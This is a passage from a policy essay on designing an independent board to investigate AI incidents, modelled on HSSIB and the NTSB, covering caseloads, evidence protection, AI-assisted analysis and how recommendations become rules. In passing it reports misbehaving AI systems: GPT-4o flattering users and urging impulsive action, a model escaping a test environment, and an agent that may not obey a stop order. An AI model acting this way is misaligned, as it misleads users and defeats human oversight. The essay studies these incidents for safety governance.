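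On these criteria, the triage tool would be a strong candidate, because people could die and the same fault could affect hospitals across the country. The Replit incident did little harm but might qualify if many companies were leaving live data exposed to agents. HSSIB rates an isolated problem in one healthcare setting as minor in scale, so an AI board that copied the criteria exactly might give too little weight to a single dramatic event, such as a model's escape from a developer's test environment. The board could add a criterion for what an event reveals about a model's behaviour elsewhere.

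HSSIB often investigates a problem at several providers at once. For four inquiries into mental health wards, its staff visited more than 40 care areas at 30 providers and met over 100 patients, relatives and carers. They found that patients and families often felt excluded from decisions about care, a pattern that would have been hard to establish from one death on one ward. A board for AI incidents could similarly visit 30 deployers to learn why companies give agents more access than the agents need.

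The health secretary had ordered those four inquiries, using a power to direct HSSIB to investigate a concern. The same power could help an AI board respond to public alarm, but the board would carry out so few investigations a year that a minister could fill much of its schedule.

A patient whose case is not part of a national inquiry has to rely on the provider's own investigation. HSSIB tries to improve these local investigations through training, and its main course had 8,686 enrolments in 2024/25. According to The Decoder, METR has proposed a similar division of labour for AI. Companies would log incidents systematically, and outside researchers would lead or review the investigations of the most serious ones. This would spare a board thousands of small cases. But local investigators work for the organisation that may be at fault, so the board would need to check some of their findings.

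### Evidence that stays closed

HSSIB's investigators can enter premises, seize items and compel people to speak to them, according to HSSIB's *How we investigate*. In return, the law protects what they collect, and anyone who knowingly or recklessly discloses protected material commits an offence. The law makes exceptions for safety risks, the purposes of an investigation, the investigation or prosecution of offences, and High Court orders. HSSIB does not assign blame, and courts cannot usually admit its reports as evidence.

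HSSIB keeps more of its evidence confidential than the American NTSB, which puts factual reports in a public docket. A nurse may speak more freely under this protection, and an AI engineer might too, but outsiders cannot check the board's conclusions against evidence they cannot see. An AI board that wanted both candour and public scrutiny could protect interviews but publish the test results and an edited version of the logs.

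In 2025, the government planned to move HSSIB into the Care Quality Commission (CQC), the regulator that inspects health and care providers. HSJ's *CQC warns Health Bill could leave it fighting itself in court* reported the CQC's warning that the move could leave it arguing against itself in the High Court. This could happen, for example, if the regulator wanted evidence for enforcement that its own investigators had a duty to protect.

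In October 2026, the government dropped the plan to transfer HSSIB's functions, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Proposals to transfer the Health Services Safety Investigations Body functions* (2026). An update to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Health Bill* (2026) fact sheet confirms that its latest proposals would preserve HSSIB's legal status. HSSIB has therefore kept its independence for now, after more than a year of expecting to lose it.

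### How far AI can stretch a small staff

AI tools could reduce the working days per case, as they did for METR's team. Even if they halved the days for every case, the board would still need 900 investigators in the heavy year, before grouping any reports. AI can summarise logs quickly, but investigators would still have to wait for companies to hand them over.

Saving staff time also requires spending on computing. METR's team used about $400,000 worth in one case. The NTSB's regular budget of $145 million is about $112,000 per new domestic case, including salaries. At METR's level of use, 3,000 investigations would cost $1.2 billion in computing alone, though few AI incidents would involve as many transcripts as the Hugging Face attack, and prices may fall.

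A board would also need special permissions. Wijk and colleagues had trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol's safety filters, which are meant to detect hacking, until OpenAI let them use the model without the filters. OpenAI also raised their processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. A less cooperative company could slow an inquiry considerably by keeping its ordinary limits in place.

The quality of the analysis is a bigger concern. Wijk and colleagues improved it somewhat by rewriting their instructions to the AI agents, but were still less confident in their understanding of this incident than of simpler ones people could investigate by hand. Their experience suggests that AI is more useful for finding relevant passages than for deciding what they mean. Investigators can check a quotation against the transcript in minutes, but checking a judgement about an agent's motive may require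 reading thousands of pages.

AI could also sort incoming reports, but this is difficult because serious cases are rare. Suppose that 500 of the heavy year's 100,000 reports describe serious incidents. A tool that recognises 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would flag 5,425 reports, of which only 450 would be serious. At 15 minutes each, reading the flagged reports would take about 170 working days of staff time, far less than reading all 100,000.

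The tool would still miss 50 serious incidents among the 94,575 reports it set aside. To have a 95% chance of finding even one of them, staff would have to read about 5,700 of those reports, chosen at random, which would take one person most of a working year. Without such checks, the board might not notice that its tool was missing a whole type of incident. Anthropic had that problem in July, when the AI agent searching its records overlooked the runs that contained the fourth intrusion.

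## How findings become rules

A board relies on others to make changes, so it could choose its cases well, explain them correctly and still fail to prevent further incidents. Aviation, which like AI has few manufacturers and many operators, has a well-established but slow process for turning a finding into a rule that binds all of them.

### The duty to answer

When the NTSB sends a recommendation to the transportation secretary, whose department includes the FAA, the secretary has 90 days to answer in writing. Section 1135 of the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* lets the secretary adopt the recommendation, adopt part of it, or refuse. The answer must include a proposed timetable for any adoption and reasons for any refusal, and the NTSB must publish it. Each year the secretary must tell Congress which recommendations about airlines remain unfinished and explain any missed deadlines.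 For urgent recommendations, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT Order 2000.2* (2026) shortens the deadline for answering to 30 days.

This duty does not extend to companies. After a fatal accident, the NTSB (2019) could only tell Southwest Airlines that it "would appreciate a response" within 90 days. It added that it would treat a reply marked confidential as no reply. A stricter 2010 EU regulation on air accident investigation gives anyone who receives a recommendation, including a company, 90 days to report what it is doing or explain why it is doing nothing.

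A recipient can meet such a deadline without deciding anything. According to The Air Current, the FAA answered some of the recommendations made after the Washington collision by promising to evaluate them, with the next update due by 31 May 2027.

### From a broken fan blade to a directive

The FAA's main tool for correcting a dangerous design is the airworthiness directive, a binding order that covers every aircraft of a given type. Anyone who flies an affected aircraft must comply with the directive, and each flight that breaks it is a separate violation. The FAA therefore doesn't have to negotiate with airlines one by one.

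The letter to Southwest followed an accident on 17 April 2018, when a fan blade broke in an engine of a Boeing 737. The blade hit the engine's casing, and pieces of the fan cowl, the cover around the casing, struck the fuselage near a window. The window came out and one passenger died (NTSB, 2019). The NTSB asked the FAA to make Boeing redesign the cowl and to make airlines fit the new design to aircraft already in service.

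| Step | Date | Time since the accident |
|---|---|---|
| NTSB sends its recommendations to the FAA | 12 December 2019 | 1 year 8 months |
| FAA proposes a directive | 12 December 2023 | 5 years 8 months |
| Directive takes effect | 8 April 2025 | 7 years |
| Last day an unmodified aircraft may fly | 31 July 2028 | 10 years 3 months |

Exactly four years passed between the recommendation and the proposal. Some of that time must have gone into engineering, because Boeing had to redesign the cowl before airlines could install anything. Cost is a poor explanation for the delay, since the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025) puts the main modification at $13,300 per aircraft, or about $26 million for the 1,979 affected aircraft on the US register.

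Consultation and drafting took another 15 months. Eight airlines asked for more time to update their maintenance programmes, and the FAA refused. United Airlines pointed out that the instructions would have required mechanics to match a repair to the aircraft's original factory paint, even if the airline had since repainted it, and the FAA changed that requirement. Operators often know such details better than a regulator, which is a reason to consult them even when doing so delays the rule.

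The directive cites the engine failures but not the NTSB. FlightGlobal's *FAA mandates 737NG nacelle changes following deadly 2018 CFM56 failure* links the directive to the Southwest accident, and the directive closely matches what the board had asked for. But the FAA might have acted on the accident alone, so it is hard to say how much difference the recommendation made.

The FAA can also move quickly. In January 2024 it grounded 171 Boeing 737-9s the day after a panel blew out of the Alaska Airlines jet. But grounding an aircraft is simpler than repairing its design, and even a software repair can take years. Twice in 2023, a device meant to protect the Boeing 737 MAX's engines let smoke into the aircraft after a bird strike. The NTSB issued an urgent recommendation to the FAA in June 2025 and sent others to European regulators, Boeing and the engine maker. AviationPros' *Government Watchdog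 Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue* reports that the companies expected to finish a software fix in 2026 and install it across the fleet by mid-2028. One FAA team wanted to change take-off procedures in the meantime, but the team with the final say refused because the change might have overloaded pilots.

### How often recommendations succeed

Since 1967, the NTSB has closed 82% of its more than 15,600 recommendations as acceptable, meaning it was satisfied with the response. Another 1,143 were still open at the end of September 2025, according to the NTSB's *FY2025 Performance and Accountability Report* (2026).

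In calendar year 2025, the NTSB closed 113 safety recommendations as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable, a success rate of 90%. Its *Safety Recommendations* page gives lower counts for the same year, 67 and 9, but a similar rate of 88%.

These rates leave out the disputes that nobody has settled:

| 2025 | Closed as acceptable | Closed as unacceptable | Still open, with an unacceptable response |
|---|---|---|---|
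| FAA | 9 | 6 | 60 |
| NHTSA | 5 | 0 | 62 |
| All transportation agencies and the Coast Guard | 36 | 7 | 197 |

The NTSB is dissatisfied with NHTSA's response to 62 open recommendations, although NHTSA's record appears perfect if only closed recommendations are counted. An AI board that wanted to report its influence honestly would have to publish figures for both open and closed recommendations, including how many responses it found unsatisfactory.

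*Up in the Air*, by Featherston, Sterman and colleagues, analysed 25 years of recommendations to the FAA. Nearly a quarter had ended with a response the NTSB considered unacceptable or had been replaced by a new recommendation after another crash. Fifteen had been open for more than a decade. In 2016, for example, the NTSB asked the FAA to require flight data recorders on all charter and air taxi flights. It has repeated the request five times, after accidents that killed at least 19 people.

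Regulators often refuse recommendations because of cost. Randy Babbitt, a former head of the FAA, told Featherston and colleagues that the agency must show that a rule's benefits justify its costs, while the NTSB can recommend whatever it thinks would improve safety. Some refusals may therefore be sound, so a low acceptance rate does not prove that a regulator is careless.

Accepted recommendations can also take years to become rules. Many cockpit voice recorders keep only the last two hours of sound, and they have often overwritten what investigators needed before the investigators arrived. In 2018 the NTSB asked for 25 hours. According to the NTSB's *Recommendations Spotlight Archive*, the FAA issued a final rule in February 2026 that covers only newly built aircraft. If a rule on keeping AI logs took eight years, the models that prompted it would be out of use long before it was issued.

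Congress can break a deadlock by ordering the FAA to carry out a particular recommendation, identified by number. The NTSB notes that Congress did this after the 737 MAX investigations.

Many recommendations need no action from a regulator. In fiscal 2025 the board issued 138, of which 56 went to federal agencies, 39 to companies and 24 to associations, according to the NTSB's *FY2027 Budget Submission*. After a seaplane crash killed ten people in 2022, the board asked De Havilland Canada for clearer maintenance instructions. The manufacturer rewrote its manual, which now requires mechanics to replace a small locking part every time they take the assembly apart. An AI developer could also act on a recommendation voluntarily, especially if the change were cheap.

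### Who could act on a recommendation about AI

Investigators of the Replit incident might have recommended that coding companies that deploy agents keep them away from live data, and that developers test whether their models obey an order to stop making changes. Neither recommendation would go to a body that could require the change across the industry, as the FAA can in aviation.

| Recipient | What it could change | Whom it can bind in the United States | Whom it can bind in the EU |
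|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model | Its customers, by contract | Its customers, by contract |
| Deployer | Scaffolding, tools and permissions | Its own staff and suppliers | Its own staff and suppliers |
| Sector regulator | Products in its field | Makers of cars, medical devices and other regulated products | Makers of regulated products |
| AI regulator | Models in general | No federal regulator exists; some states can enforce limited duties | Developers of general-purpose models |
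| Standards body | Tests and specifications | Nobody | Nobody, though following an official standard helps a company show compliance |
| Government buyer | Contract terms | Its suppliers | Its suppliers |
| Legislature | The law | Everyone under its jurisdiction | Everyone under its jurisdiction |

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission has the broadest reach of the existing agencies, because it can act against unfair or deceptive conduct in most industries. In 2021 it required the company behind the photo app Ever to delete models built from users' pictures. But the commission proceeds one company at a time, and a dangerous model is not necessarily an unfair or deceptive product. NIST can write good guidance on almost any subject, but nobody has to follow it unless a contract or law requires it.

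A federal agency could refuse to buy coding agents that can reach live data by default. A supplier might then change that default for all its customers to avoid maintaining two products, but a developer with few government contracts could ignore the demand.

The EU is better placed to deal with developers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to require the developer of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious systemic risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An accident report could supply the evidence for such action, though the Commission can act without one. National authorities will have similar powers over high-risk products once the postponed rules apply.

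Even in Europe, two companies could receive the same recommendation and neither act on it. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a "many hands" problem, in which several companies build and run an agent and none is clearly responsible for the result. They argue that requiring the provider to disclose information does not solve this problem. A board could at least send each company its own recommendation, with one change to make and a deadline for responding.

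### How a fix travels

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users and agree with them far too readily. OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On 27 April, the company changed the system prompt to limit the problem. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT every week, and none of them had to install anything.

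In a post-mortem on 2 May, OpenAI blamed a combination of changes to the model's training. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the training signal that limited flattery. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. But OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for flattery, and the other results looked good, so it released the model. It promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release in future.

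OpenAI could move that fast because it had an acceptable older version to go back to. If every earlier version had shared the fault, it would have had to retrain the model and test the result. The repair also reached only OpenAI's customers. Another developer that trained on users' ratings could have made the same mistake, and nobody had the authority to make it test for flattery first. After the Southwest accident, the NTSB addressed this problem by also recommending that the FAA make all manufacturers analyse how a broken blade could damage the structure around an engine. AI developers can repair their own models without a regulator's help, but there is no equivalent way to make the whole industry act on a lesson from one incident.

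A central fix also doesn't reach some of the developer's own customers. OpenAI and other developers sell businesses access to dated versions of a model, which stay the same until the developer retires them. A deployer that has tested its product on one version has good reason to keep it. A hospital that kept its triage tool on the older version would have avoided the faulty update, but it would also miss the eventual correction. The developer can solve this by setting a deadline and then switching off the old version. This is more effective than the FAA's deadline for unmodified 737s because no customer can keep using the old version.

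Switching a model off too soon could cause other harm. Deployers may have written their instructions to suit its quirks, and individual users can become attached to it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, so many people objected that the company brought the older model back for paying customers within days.

A fix that works in one place may not work elsewhere. Gardhouse and colleagues recount how Anthropic put its Claude model in charge of an office vending machine, where it lost money. With better models and more oversight, the system did much better at Anthropic's offices. The same system then lost more than $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal, where it gave away a games console and ordered live fish. A board would need to check a fix at several deployers before closing a recommendation.

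Open-weight models are the hardest to correct. A developer can publish a better version but cannot withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. Each deployer has to hear about the problem, replace the model and repeat any extra training it has done. Software makers faced much the same task with the Log4j flaw. A regulator could ban the faulty version, but enforcing the ban would mean finding everyone who runs it.

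### Giving findings force

The least burdensome option is for Congress to require any developer that receives a recommendation to publish a response, giving either a timetable for adopting it or reasons for refusing. A 90-day deadline is long for companies that update their models every few weeks, so the 30-day limit for urgent aviation recommendations would be a better starting point. This duty to respond would work best on well-known firms whose customers read the responses. It would have little effect on obscure deployers, and a board could not correspond with a million of them. The board would have to reach them through trade associations, cloud companies and the developers themselves.

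Under automatic review, a stronger option, a regulator would have to examine each recommendation by a fixed date and then either propose a rule or publish its reasons for not doing so. This would prevent recommendations from staying open for a decade, as some to the FAA have, while still letting the regulator weigh costs and consult the companies affected. The workload should be manageable, since the NTSB issued only 46 new aviation recommendations in fiscal 2025. In the EU, the Commission could review recommendations on general-purpose models. The United States would first have to choose or create a regulator for these models.

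The third option is to let the investigator issue orders. NHTSA already combines the two roles for cars, and manufacturers take its inquiries seriously because a recall may follow. Yet engineers who know that an answer could get their product shut down have a reason to say as little as possible. Cruise's staff left out the dragging when they met officials who could suspend its permits. An investigator with this power might also have to examine a later accident caused by its own order. Like a regulator, it would have to consult on its orders, estimate their costs and defend them in court, which would leave less time for investigating.

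But recommendations may have no effect if no regulator can act on them. The Cyber Safety Review Board's advice was not binding. Microsoft did make changes, but it had large customers to reassure. Supporters of a powerful board can fairly argue that candid evidence is of little use if a company is free to ignore the report.

The claim about candour is repeated more often than the evidence justifies. Companies have other reasons to stay quiet, above all lawsuits, and Cruise might have been no franker with an investigator who had no power over its permits. Investigators can also subpoena logs from an unwilling company. But subpoenas are less good at getting an engineer's honest account of why a test went ahead, and AI investigators depend heavily on such accounts because they have no wreckage to examine. This is a reason to keep investigation separate from regulation, provided that a regulator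 has the power to give orders and must either use it or explain why not. In an emergency, the board could ask the regulator for a restriction and get a quick decision, as the NTSB did after the Washington collision.

Until the United States has such a regulator, state law offers a partial substitute. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish a safety plan and lets the attorney general seek a fine if they break it. A board could ask a developer to add a recommended test to its plan. If the developer agreed, skipping the test would become a violation. The developer could remove the test later but would have to publish its reasons.
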